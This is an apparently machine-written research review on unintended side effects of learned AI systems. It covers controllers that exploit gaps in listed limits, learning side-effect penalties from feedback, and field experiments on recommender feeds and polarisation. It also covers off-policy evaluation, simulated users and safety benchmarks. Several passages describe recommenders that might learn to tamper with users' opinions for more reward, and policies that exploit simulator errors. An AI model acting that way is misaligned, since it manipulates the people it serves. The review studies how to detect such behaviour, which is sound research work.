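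It is unclear whether this system used reinforcement learning. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) counts the BCOOLER trials as field experiments but excludes Google's data centres for lack of a public primary source showing that the controller was not predictive control. Predictive control uses a model to forecast the results of possible actions and picks the best, which also fits Gamble and Gao's description. But Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call BCOOLER's core algorithm "similar" to the one in the data centres, which makes reinforcement learning likely but does not confirm it. The answer matters little for the dispute about limits, since either kind of controller can exploit a gap in the list.

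### Learning side effects from feedback

If a list of limits will have gaps, designers can plan to fill them after deployment. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) proposes a method for avoiding harms that are unwelcome but not dangerous. One example is a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box across a room, because its designers didn't consider rugs.

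The robot first collects feedback on which actions cause side effects. It then trains a model to predict the penalty for actions on which it has no feedback. Finally, it makes a new plan that minimises the predicted penalty without doing its task too much worse:

$$\min_\pi N(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le C^* + \delta$$

Here $N(\pi)$ is the expected penalty for side effects under policy $\pi$, $C(\pi)$ is the expected cost of the task, such as time, and $C^*$ is the lowest possible cost. The slack $\delta$ is the extra cost that the user will accept. Suppose the robot has three routes:

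| Route | Time (minutes) | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug | 20 | 20 |
| Over one corner of the rug | 22 | 5 |
| Around the rug | 26 | 0 |

With no slack, the robot goes straight across. With 3 minutes of slack it crosses the corner, and with 6 it goes around. To find the slack needed to avoid all known side effects, the method removes every action that causes one and solves the task again. The slack needed is the extra time the new route takes, here $26-20=6$ minutes. If no route remains, the robot can't avoid all the side effects, and the user has to choose the slack.

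An impact penalty would require someone to decide how many extra minutes are worth taking to avoid a given amount of dirt. With slack, the user only has to say how many extra minutes are acceptable, although someone still has to rank the side effects by severity. But the method will use all the permitted slack even for a tiny improvement. With a slack of 5 minutes, for example, the robot would choose a 25-minute route with a penalty of 4 over a 22-minute route with a penalty of 5.

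Unlike a fixed limit, which caps the harm even if performance suffers, the slack method caps the loss of performance and lets some harm remain. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore restrict it to side effects that are not critical to safety. A fixed limit is needed to keep a server room from overheating, but may not be needed to keep a rug clean.

They compared several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
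|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Scores randomly chosen actions | People can rarely give exact scores |
| Strict approval | Rejects any action with a side effect | Mild and severe effects look the same |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severe side effects | The robot never learns about mild ones |
| Correction | Stops the robot and names a better action | Someone has to watch constantly |
| Demonstration | Performs the task acceptably | The robot learns nothing about situations not shown |

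The tests simulated pushing a box and driving past puddles without splashing pedestrians, both on 15-by-15 grids. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced side effects with 500 answers. Corrections needed fewer answers, while demonstrations did not always work, even in large numbers. The robot could also learn by exploring, as long as it received the penalty for each side effect. When side effects were avoidable, a slack of 15% of the task's cost or less was usually enough to avoid them all.

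An impact penalty did poorly in the same tests when it used a learned model of side effects, but sometimes came close to the best possible result with a perfect model. This comparison is weak evidence about impact penalties in general, because the researchers had to modify the method to fit their tests. Their version penalised side effects identified through feedback, whereas the original is meant to catch harms nobody has identified.

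Designers still need some foresight when a robot learns from feedback. When the researchers removed floor type from the box-pushing robot's inputs, it could no longer learn properly from feedback. The same push was sometimes acceptable and sometimes not, and the robot could not distinguish rug from bare floor. Designers therefore don't have to know that dirtying a rug is bad, but they do have to give the robot some input that differs when there is a rug.

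The method also assumes that harm follows immediately from a single action. It can't handle harm that arises only from a sequence of actions, unless the penalty can be divided among those actions. For example, a viewer who becomes polarised after months of videos could not easily say which video to reject.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) extends the same ordering of objectives to robots whose combined actions cause harm. The robots have independent tasks but share a penalty for side effects. This addresses cases like the thermostats that together overload a grid, if somebody can measure the joint harm and coordinate the machines.

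People can also change the surroundings instead of the robot. In the box-pushing example, someone could move the rug, which works even when the robot cannot avoid the rug or learn about it. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite warehouses that covered their skylights to reduce glare for robots, and proposals to redesign roads for self-driving cars. Gilbert and colleagues, however, treat a city redesigned around such cars as a harm to be prevented. The cases differ in who decides, because a rug's owner can move it without asking anyone, while a street belongs to everyone who uses it.

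The BCOOLER team wrote limits in advance, watched the plant and changed the limits when experts found mistakes. They worked out these changes in meetings rather than with an algorithm, and Luo and colleagues suggest making more direct use of human feedback in future. For a plant with experienced staff and a fallback controller, the evidence favours combining limits with feedback in this way over using a supposedly complete list or no list.

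### Evidence that would settle it

The trials measured how well BCOOLER stayed within the limits on its list, but testing whether the list was complete requires checking for harm outside it. Alternating the controllers by day makes this fairly easy for effects that appear quickly. Researchers could compare occupants' complaints, humidity, water use and the whole building's electricity use on the two sets of days. If nothing outside the list was worse on the learned controller's days, that would be good evidence that the list was adequate for that building.

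Alternating two controllers by day cannot show which one causes slow damage, because both run the same chillers. To measure wear, researchers would need to assign different controllers to similar plants and follow the plants for years.

Another useful measure is how many new limits each new site requires. The list is getting close to complete for one kind of building if engineers write 83 limits for the first building and add 40 for the second, 15 for the third and 2 for the tenth, but not if every site still needs 40 more. Luo and colleagues report that a checklist of data faults from their first site made the second much quicker to prepare, but they don't give the number of new limits per site.

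Before deployment, engineers could also estimate how many hazards they have missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams list hazards independently. One finds 40, the other finds 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The second team found 25 of the first team's 40 hazards, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are $50/0.625 = 80$ in total. The combined list has 65, so about 15 are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because both teams tend to think of the same obvious hazards.

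A direct comparison would test the rival methods on the same equipment. One plant could run with fixed limits alone, another with an added impact penalty, and a third with penalties learned from feedback, all with the same fallback controller. Inspectors who did not know which method each plant used would record any harm, including harm that no designer had listed. So far, the impact penalties and the slack method have been tested mainly in simulations, where the researchers chose the hidden harm and knew where to look for it.

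## Do deployed recommenders change what people want or believe?

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender gained clicks by polarising its users, but the researchers had designed the simulated users to polarise easily. Critics argue that real people are harder to influence. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues say it is a misperception that social media is a primary cause of polarisation, or that algorithms are largely responsible for the false content people see.

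The dispute involves three separate claims:

- Exposure: ranking changes what people see.
- Influence: ranking changes people's attitudes, wants or wellbeing.
- Tampering: a system learned to change people because changed people yielded more reward.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, a randomly ordered feed could change someone's mind even though no algorithm had learned to do so.

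### What ranking puts in the feed

There is strong evidence that recommenders change what people see. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

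The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), which on a bell curve would move the average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each.

Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the newest ones, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the newest political ones. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and partisanship fell. But partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from the other side disappeared, so a feed built on stated preferences could show people less from their political opponents.

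The open design of the social network Bluesky lets researchers build the ranking themselves. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The feed ranked by predicted engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

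People with the engagement-ranked feed also came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. These changes in belief are also evidence of influence. But the users' posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. A third feed, which demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters, exposed users to less outrage than the engagement-ranked feed did. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-ranked feed did.

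### Experiments on attitudes

Meta and outside academics ran the largest experiments during the 2020 US election, on Facebook and Instagram. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning, which reduced these posts from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw. In a companion experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feeds with newest-first ones. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But Milli and colleagues note that there was no significant change in affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

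For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube with real videos and recommendations. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. Each time, a balanced version offered two videos from each side, while a slanted version offered three that agreed with the last video and one that did not. In the fourth, some participants watched a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, to test whether YouTube leads people down a "rabbit hole". On the real site, the researchers found that the recommendations after an extreme video were slightly more moderate.

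The slanted version changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos among conservatives' choices was 12 percentage points lower than with the balanced version, and among liberals' choices it was 6 points higher. But in the first three experiments, the slant had only two significant effects on policy attitudes, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other researchers have changed feeds without a platform's help, using browser extensions that reorder posts as a page loads. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X (formerly Twitter) that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, then showed some people fewer of these posts and others more. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings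 on Facebook, Reddit and X. These promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or news from reliable outlets.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested X's feed ranking in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first one, and the researchers paid people to use a randomly assigned one of the two. They could therefore measure the effects of both switching the ranking on and switching it off.

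| Experiment | Participants | Length of treatment | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | No significant change on eight measures |
| Liu and colleagues, copy of YouTube | 8,883 | About 23 minutes | Little or none |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 1,256 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 degrees colder with more |
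| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Affective polarisation 0.027 SD lower |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Views on policy and news 0.12 SD more conservative after switching ranking on, no significant change after switching it off |

The degrees are points on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Both of Piccardi and colleagues' estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals from about 0.2 degrees to more than 4. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 SD would move someone at the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and a shift of 0.027 SD would move them to the 51st.

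Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues both compare the effects they found to two or three years' growth in American polarisation. That growth was slow, at about 0.6 degrees a year according to Stray and colleagues, so the effects are smaller than the comparison makes them sound. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings only during the trial and just after it, so their experiment does not show whether the change lasted.

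Wellbeing has changed even less than attitudes. Neither Stray and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on wellbeing. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by 4 to 5 points out of 100, but the difference had disappeared in a later survey. Better content can also make a feed less pleasant. Participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes.

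### Why the null results are disputed

Switching a ranking off may not undo its effects. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 11.7% of people who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked one followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. A newest-first feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so posts from accounts found through the ranking keep appearing after it is switched off. The 2020 experiment with newest-first feeds may therefore have compared two groups that years of ranking had already influenced.

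This explanation is plausible but unproven. Only about 1,200 of Gauthier and colleagues' participants had been using the newest-first feed beforehand, and they had chosen it themselves. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, but people who choose that feed may also differ in personality.

The new follows are the closest thing in these experiments to evidence that a recommender changed what users want. But the ranking may have just helped people find accounts they would have liked anyway, and we can't tell which happened from the follows alone.

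Another explanation is that the Facebook experiment changed too little political content to matter. Political content made up 6.9% of what the typical user saw. At that rate, someone who views 267 posts a day sees about 18 political ones, of which about 10 come from like-minded sources. Cutting those 10 by a third removes three or four posts a day.

Demoting every post from like-minded sources also hid much harmless content, such as family photos, and reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of views. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility and cut exposure to them by 91%, which may be why they found an effect within a week.

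Sample size is a less convincing explanation. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight measures. They calculated that their sample could detect a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 SD, which is smaller than the effect Stray and colleagues found on a similar measure.

Nyhan and colleagues suggest that persuasion is difficult, especially during a presidential election. Participants also sought out content they agreed with, and those who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to engage with each one they saw. But for ethical reasons the researchers reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they accept that an increase might polarise people more than a reduction depolarises them.

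Some researchers also worry about experiments run in partnership with a platform. Meta could not block publication of the results of the 2020 experiment, and the academics were unpaid and preregistered their analysis plan. These safeguards protect the analysis, but the experiment could test only Facebook as it was in 2020. Independent experiments have a different weakness, because a platform can change its algorithm during a trial without telling the researchers.

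### Slow and population-wide effects

A three-month trial can miss a change that takes years. If a ranking steadily increased people's polarisation by 0.01 SD a month, the effect would be 0.03 SD after three months but 0.6 SD after five years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of earlier Facebook use, and they recommend longer experiments or experiments on new users.

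Stray and colleagues think six months was probably long enough for their study, because people usually adjust to a platform change within about three months. That estimate comes from industry experience with platform use, but political attitudes may change more slowly.

The YouTube experiments were much shorter. Liu and colleagues reply that their 23-minute sessions were long for persuasion research. In comparable studies from one journal, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and many found effects. Their result is therefore good evidence against rapid persuasion by slanted recommendations on the two issues they tested, but it does not address gradual change. In an earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), Liu, Baum and colleagues also acknowledge practical limits on the size of effect that academic experiments can detect.

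Averages can also hide a large effect on a few people, like the vulnerable 2% in Williams and colleagues' simulation. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant effect in any of 272 subgroup tests, but they defined the groups by traits such as ideology and digital literacy, which may not identify the people who are easiest to influence.

Each of these trials changed only some people's feeds, so, like ordinary A/B tests, they could not measure how creators would adapt to a platform-wide change. Participants also continued to talk to people with ordinary feeds. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their trial did, because people who became less polarised would share less polarising content and creators would adapt to the new ranking. This is reasonable, but creators might instead learn to make hostile posts look constructive, much as they use misleading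 headlines to attract clicks.

Even the newest-first feed is an imperfect baseline. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking affects whom people follow and what creators post, and both determine what appears in a newest-first feed. Comparing the ranked and newest-first feeds may therefore understate the total effect of ranking.

### Has any system learned to change people?

These experiments provide good evidence for exposure and some for influence, but none tests tampering. Researchers chose the ranking rules in the browser extensions and did not train the rankings to benefit from changes in users. On the copy of YouTube, the recommendations depended on the last video, not the viewer's history, so the experiment could not reveal a strategy that unfolds over many recommendations to one person.

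Milli et al. and Gauthier et al. studied a real platform's ranking, but only from the outside. A system may promote angry posts because they get replies today, or because they make people angrier and more likely to reply next month. The feed could look the same in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know the reward, the discount factor and the training method, which platforms rarely disclose in full.

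Public information about Twitter suggests a simpler process than tampering. According to Milli and colleagues, in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Ranking by such predictions can promote anger without any plan to make people angrier. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects of X's ranking may depend on the preferences of X's owner, which could influence the feed without any learning.

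Tampering also requires that changed users yield more reward. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains that platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising and so gain when people spend longer on them. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment as causal evidence that toxic content gets more engagement. This evidence suggests that a toxic post can be profitable at the time, but it doesn't show that the post makes people more profitable users later.

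Evidence on that point is indirect and mixed. X's ranking raised engagement by 0.14 SD among people who switched to it. But the posts it showed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so people may have engaged more because the posts were more appealing, not because they had changed. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, feelings towards the other party shifted in both directions, but time on X, posting and sharing did not change significantly.

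Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings reduced polarisation overall. Daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If polarised users were always more profitable, time should have fallen on all three platforms. But the new rankings also changed the posts users saw, which could have affected time directly, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of users becoming less polarised.

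### An experiment that would test tampering

A direct test would compare recommenders that differ only in what they gain from changing people. A platform could train three versions with the same model and the same catalogue, then assign users to them at random:

| Version | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Short horizon | The next click |
| Long horizon | All clicks over the following months |
| Long horizon, no credit for influence | The same clicks, but predicted as if recommendations had not changed the user's opinions |

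The version with no credit for influence would use Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective. If people changed more under the ordinary long-horizon version than under this one, the likely cause would be the reward the ordinary version received for changing them. Comparing it only with the short-horizon version would not isolate that cause, because a long-horizon system can also plan in harmless ways, such as recommending the first episode of a series that someone will want to finish. Each version would have to learn only from its own users, or it could learn behavior from another version's data.

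Researchers would survey users' attitudes outside the platform, since clicks depend on both the person and the feed. They would also need a record of every item shown and how likely the recommender was to choose it. With these records, they could check whether the long-horizon version gave up clicks early to gain more later, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did.

To find out whether the changes in users increased clicks, researchers could occasionally show everyone the same set of items. In the earlier worked example, a neutral user clicks on a partisan item 40% of the time and a polarised user 80% of the time. After 30 partisan recommendations, 96% of initially neutral users would be polarised, so about 78% of the group would click on the first partisan item in the common set, compared with 40% of users who had seen only balanced items. Both groups would see the same item, so the gap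 would come from a change in the users. If attitudes had changed but clicks on the common set had not risen, that would be evidence of influence without tampering. The set would have to cover many subjects, because polarised users might click less on everything else.

The trial should run for at least a year and include new users, because people who have used a ranked feed for years may already have changed. To measure how creators respond, the platform could assign whole communities that rarely interact with each other, such as speakers of different languages, though it would need many of them for a fair comparison.

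Such a trial could harm people if the long-horizon version learned to manipulate them. Nyhan and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem and set a rule to stop their experiment early if measures of participants' welfare changed much more than expected. The risk is easier to justify on a platform that already uses a long-horizon recommender, because nobody in the trial would get a riskier feed than they would otherwise.

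To run this test, outsiders would need the platform's cooperation or an open network such as Bluesky, where they could train the recommenders themselves. A browser extension would not be enough, because it can reorder posts but cannot change what a platform's model learns. Brady and colleagues' experiment shows that independent researchers can run their own rankings on Bluesky, but a test of tampering would probably need more than 2,000 people and eight weeks.

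## Can side effects be detected before or during deployment?

A year-long trial on live users is a slow and risky way to discover that a recommender manipulates people. Engineers can test most machine learning models faster and more safely by running the finished model on data they set aside and counting its mistakes. If they test a cat detector on 10,000 labelled photos, the error rate they measure will be within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate at least 95% of the time, however the detector works.

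That test works because the photos are the same whichever detector is used. A policy's actions, however, affect what it observes next, so a new policy creates conditions that the old data lack. For example, the logs of a recommender that showed mostly balanced items contain few polarised viewers, so they give little evidence of how a new recommender would treat such viewers or how many it would create. Physical plants have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues note that data-centre logs come from routine, rule-based control and cover only a small part of the possible conditions. *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* makes the more general point that guarantees developed for static datasets do not always hold under feedback.

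### Reweighting old logs

Off-policy evaluation gives more weight to the logged sequences that the new policy would have produced more often. The probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a particular sequence $\tau$ of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ is

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $p$ gives the probabilities of the first state and of each later one. If $G(\tau)$ is the return from the sequence, the expected return of the new policy is

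$$\sum_\tau P_{\text{new}}(\tau)\, G(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, \frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\, G(\tau)$$

The right-hand side is an average over sequences from the old policy, which are the ones in the log. The probabilities $p$ describe the plant or the person and are the same under both policies, so they cancel. This leaves the importance weight

$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

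The analyst multiplies each logged return by its weight and averages the results. This estimate is correct on average, as Jiang and Xie explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025). The method needs no model of how viewers respond, and it works even if their opinions are hidden. The same weights apply to anything else in the log, so the analyst can estimate engine starts or survey answers the same way as clicks.

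The difficulty is that the estimate can vary enormously from one log to another. Suppose that an old recommender chose balanced and partisan items with even odds, and a new one would choose partisan items 90% of the time. Each partisan item in the log has a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and each balanced item has a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The weights average 1, but the mean squared weight is

$$0.5 \times 1.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64$$

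Over ten items, the weights multiply and the mean squared weight grows to $1.64^{10} \approx 141$. Analysts convert this into an effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that the effective sample size equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal, and is far smaller when a few dominate. In the example, it is about the number of sessions divided by 141, so 10,000 logged sessions give an effective sample size of about 71. With 20 items per session, the divisor is nearly 20,000, and even a million sessions give only about 50.

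So much data is wasted because the new recommender rarely behaves like the one that produced the logs. The new one would show at least nine partisan items out of ten in 74% of sessions, but only 1.1% of the logged sessions have that many. About 107 sessions out of 10,000 therefore receive most of the weight.

In the earlier worked example, where each partisan item has a 10% chance of polarising a neutral viewer, the new recommender would polarise 61% of neutral viewers within ten items. If the platform had surveyed all 10,000 logged viewers afterwards, the reweighted estimate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a live trial on 10,000 viewers. Small changes are much easier to evaluate from logged data. If the new recommender chose partisan items only 55% of the time, the 10,000 logged sessions would be about as informative as 9,050 sessions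 from a live trial.

When a learned policy is evaluated on real data, the result can depend on very few patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates learned treatment policies for stroke patients from hospital records. In one analysis, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21% of the total, compared with a commonly recommended minimum of 10%. The largest weight was nearly a quadrillion. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) found that on long sequences, calculations with the weights often produced numbers too large for the computer to store. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) reports the effective sample size beside its estimates, which helps researchers avoid a policy whose high score depends on a handful of patients.

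### Overlap and its repairs

Reweighting fails if the old policy never took an action that the new one would take. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) states that, for one version of the method, every combination of state and action that the new policy can reach must have a nonzero probability of appearing in the data. If the old recommender never showed partisan items, no amount of its data can reveal their effects. Random exploration adds the missing actions to the data, but it also exposes people or equipment to them.

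The analyst also has to know why the old policy acted as it did. Suppose an operator opened a valve because he heard a strange noise, and the log records the valve but not the noise. If the analyst reweights this data, the estimated effect of opening the valve will include the effect of whatever was causing the noise.

There are several ways to reduce the variance:

- Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sequences. The estimate can then never fall outside the range of the logged returns, but the same 107 sessions still dominate it.
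- Clipping puts a ceiling on the weights. With a ceiling of 10, sessions with nine or ten partisan items would have 29% of the total weight instead of 74%. The estimate becomes steadier because it mostly ignores the new recommender's typical behaviour.
- A doubly robust estimate uses a model to predict returns and applies the weights only to the model's errors. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) shows that its variance can still explode when the old policy rarely took the new policy's actions.
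- Marginalised weights compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, instead of comparing whole sequences.

Marginalised weights can recover the most data. Jiang and Xie give the example of a system with only one state, where the effect of an action never depends on what came before. In such a system, the ten-item sessions contain 100,000 separate choices with a mean squared weight of 1.64, so they are worth about 61,000 choices instead of 71 sessions.

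That gain depends on the recorded state containing everything that matters for the future. If it leaves out the viewer's opinions, the method treats a neutral viewer and a polarised one as the same, so it can miss the harm it is supposed to detect. Weighting whole sequences avoids this error but needs far more data. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) reports that evaluation can become exponentially hard when the old policy's choices depended on history, as a recommender's usually do.

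### Simulated users

A simulator can generate sessions that don't appear in the logs, but these may be inaccurate because the simulator's designers usually fit it to those same logs.

Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues built one of the better-tested simulators (*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, 2024). It models how new YouTube Music users respond when the app asks them to pick artists they like. They trained neural networks on logged sessions to predict whether a user would select each artist and when the user would stop. They then ran simulated users through the real production software to test a new policy for choosing which artists to show. The table compares the predicted change from the old policy with the changes measured in a live test and after launch. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

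| | Users | Change in artists selected | Change in artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test | 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer than the live test. It also ranked three other policies in the same order as a larger live trial, while only one of three smaller trials did. The matching ranking is weak evidence, because a random guess would get the order right one time in six and the differences were smaller than their margins of error. Hsu and colleagues attribute the simulator's accuracy to varied training data and to new policies that did not differ radically from the old ones. Reweighting also works best under these conditions.

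Newer simulators use language models to play the users. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) give each artificial user a personality and a daily schedule, so that someone might look for food after work or have little time to browse. They checked these users against real ratings and shopping sessions, and compared the predicted number of pages people visited with the actual number in 55 past A/B tests on a food platform. When the platform adopted settings that had done well in the simulation, engagement and satisfaction rose among real users.

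None of these checks shows whether simulated people change their opinions as real people do. Bougie and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated contexts may miss rare events and sudden changes in preference. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommender research, finds that work on making simulators realistic mainly models people's actions, such as clicks and ratings. A better check for side effects would be to repeat the field experiments on X and Facebook with simulated users and measure whether their attitudes shift by the same small amounts as real users' did.

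Simulated users can also be easier to satisfy than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers of the same airline and retail assistants. The models gave all their details at once, seldom expressed real uncertainty and, unlike people, adjusted to the assistant's mistakes without complaining. Assistants therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier studies in which tests with simulated users produced poor estimates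 of an assistant's performance and hid differences between demographic groups.

A policy trained in a simulator will learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as the heating controller in Darmstadt may have done. Suppose that after each clickbait video, 5% of real viewers leave but only 3% of simulated ones do. After 30 such videos, 40% of the simulated viewers remain but only 21% of the real ones. The simulator understates how many viewers clickbait drives away, so a recommender that maximises views in it will show too much clickbait.

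Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how well training with simulated users carries over to real people. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulators and had 283 participants compare the results. The first copy trained with a language model told to play a user. It earned more reward during training, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 51% of the time, about the same as chance. They preferred a second copy, trained with a simulator built from real users' messages, 58% of the time. The first copy also did much worse when tested with the second copy's simulator. Testing a policy on a simulator it did not train with is therefore an easy way to detect gains that may not carry over to people, although two simulators can share the same error.

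### What safety benchmarks measure

Benchmarks let researchers compare training methods on identical simulated tasks. In Safety Gymnasium, one of the most widely used, simulated robots earn reward for tasks such as reaching a goal or moving forward. In the tasks used in *SB-TRPO* (2025), robots incur a cost for touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe region or exceeding a speed limit. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the benchmark is meant to test whether a robot can learn its task without sacrificing safety during training.

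*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt and extended this kind of benchmark to run much faster. It compared seven safe-learning methods and one ordinary method on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 24 tests. A method counted as safe on a test if its average penalty for unsafe behavior stayed below 25 per episode. The safe method that earned the most reward won the test.

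| Method | How it handles costs | Tests on which it was safe | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores them | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts them from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a multiplier more responsively | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining cost budget to the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while costs exceed the limit | 71% | 8 |
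| FOCOPS | Makes small updates with a bound on cost | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |

The safest method, PPOLag, seldom earned high rewards, and P3O, which had the most wins, exceeded the cost limit on more than a quarter of the tests. Learning from camera images was harder. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tried with images learned a useful policy. They also found that results varied widely between training runs. The margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two runs per method and 22% with five, so comparisons based on two or three runs can be misleading.

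The problem is harder when a robot isn't given the safety limits. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) tests methods that infer those limits by watching an expert. On one Safety Gymnasium task, two existing methods cut penalties for unsafe behavior by 91% but kept only 14% and 20% of the reward earned by a robot that ignored those penalties. The paper's own method balanced safety and reward much better on that task, but on another its reward fell slightly below zero.

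Even a perfect score would show little about unlisted side effects. In these results, a robot on a task with a boundary could spend 24 steps of every episode outside it and still count as "safe". The average can also hide a rare disaster. In one CRAX task, a robot pushes a block across an arena with hazards, and only the robot's own contact with a hazard counts, even if it pushes the block straight through one. These tasks also don't include people whose wants could change, or other companies' machines. SafeLife and the small tests for hidden incentives do measure harm that the reward leaves out, but each covers only the kind its designers built in.

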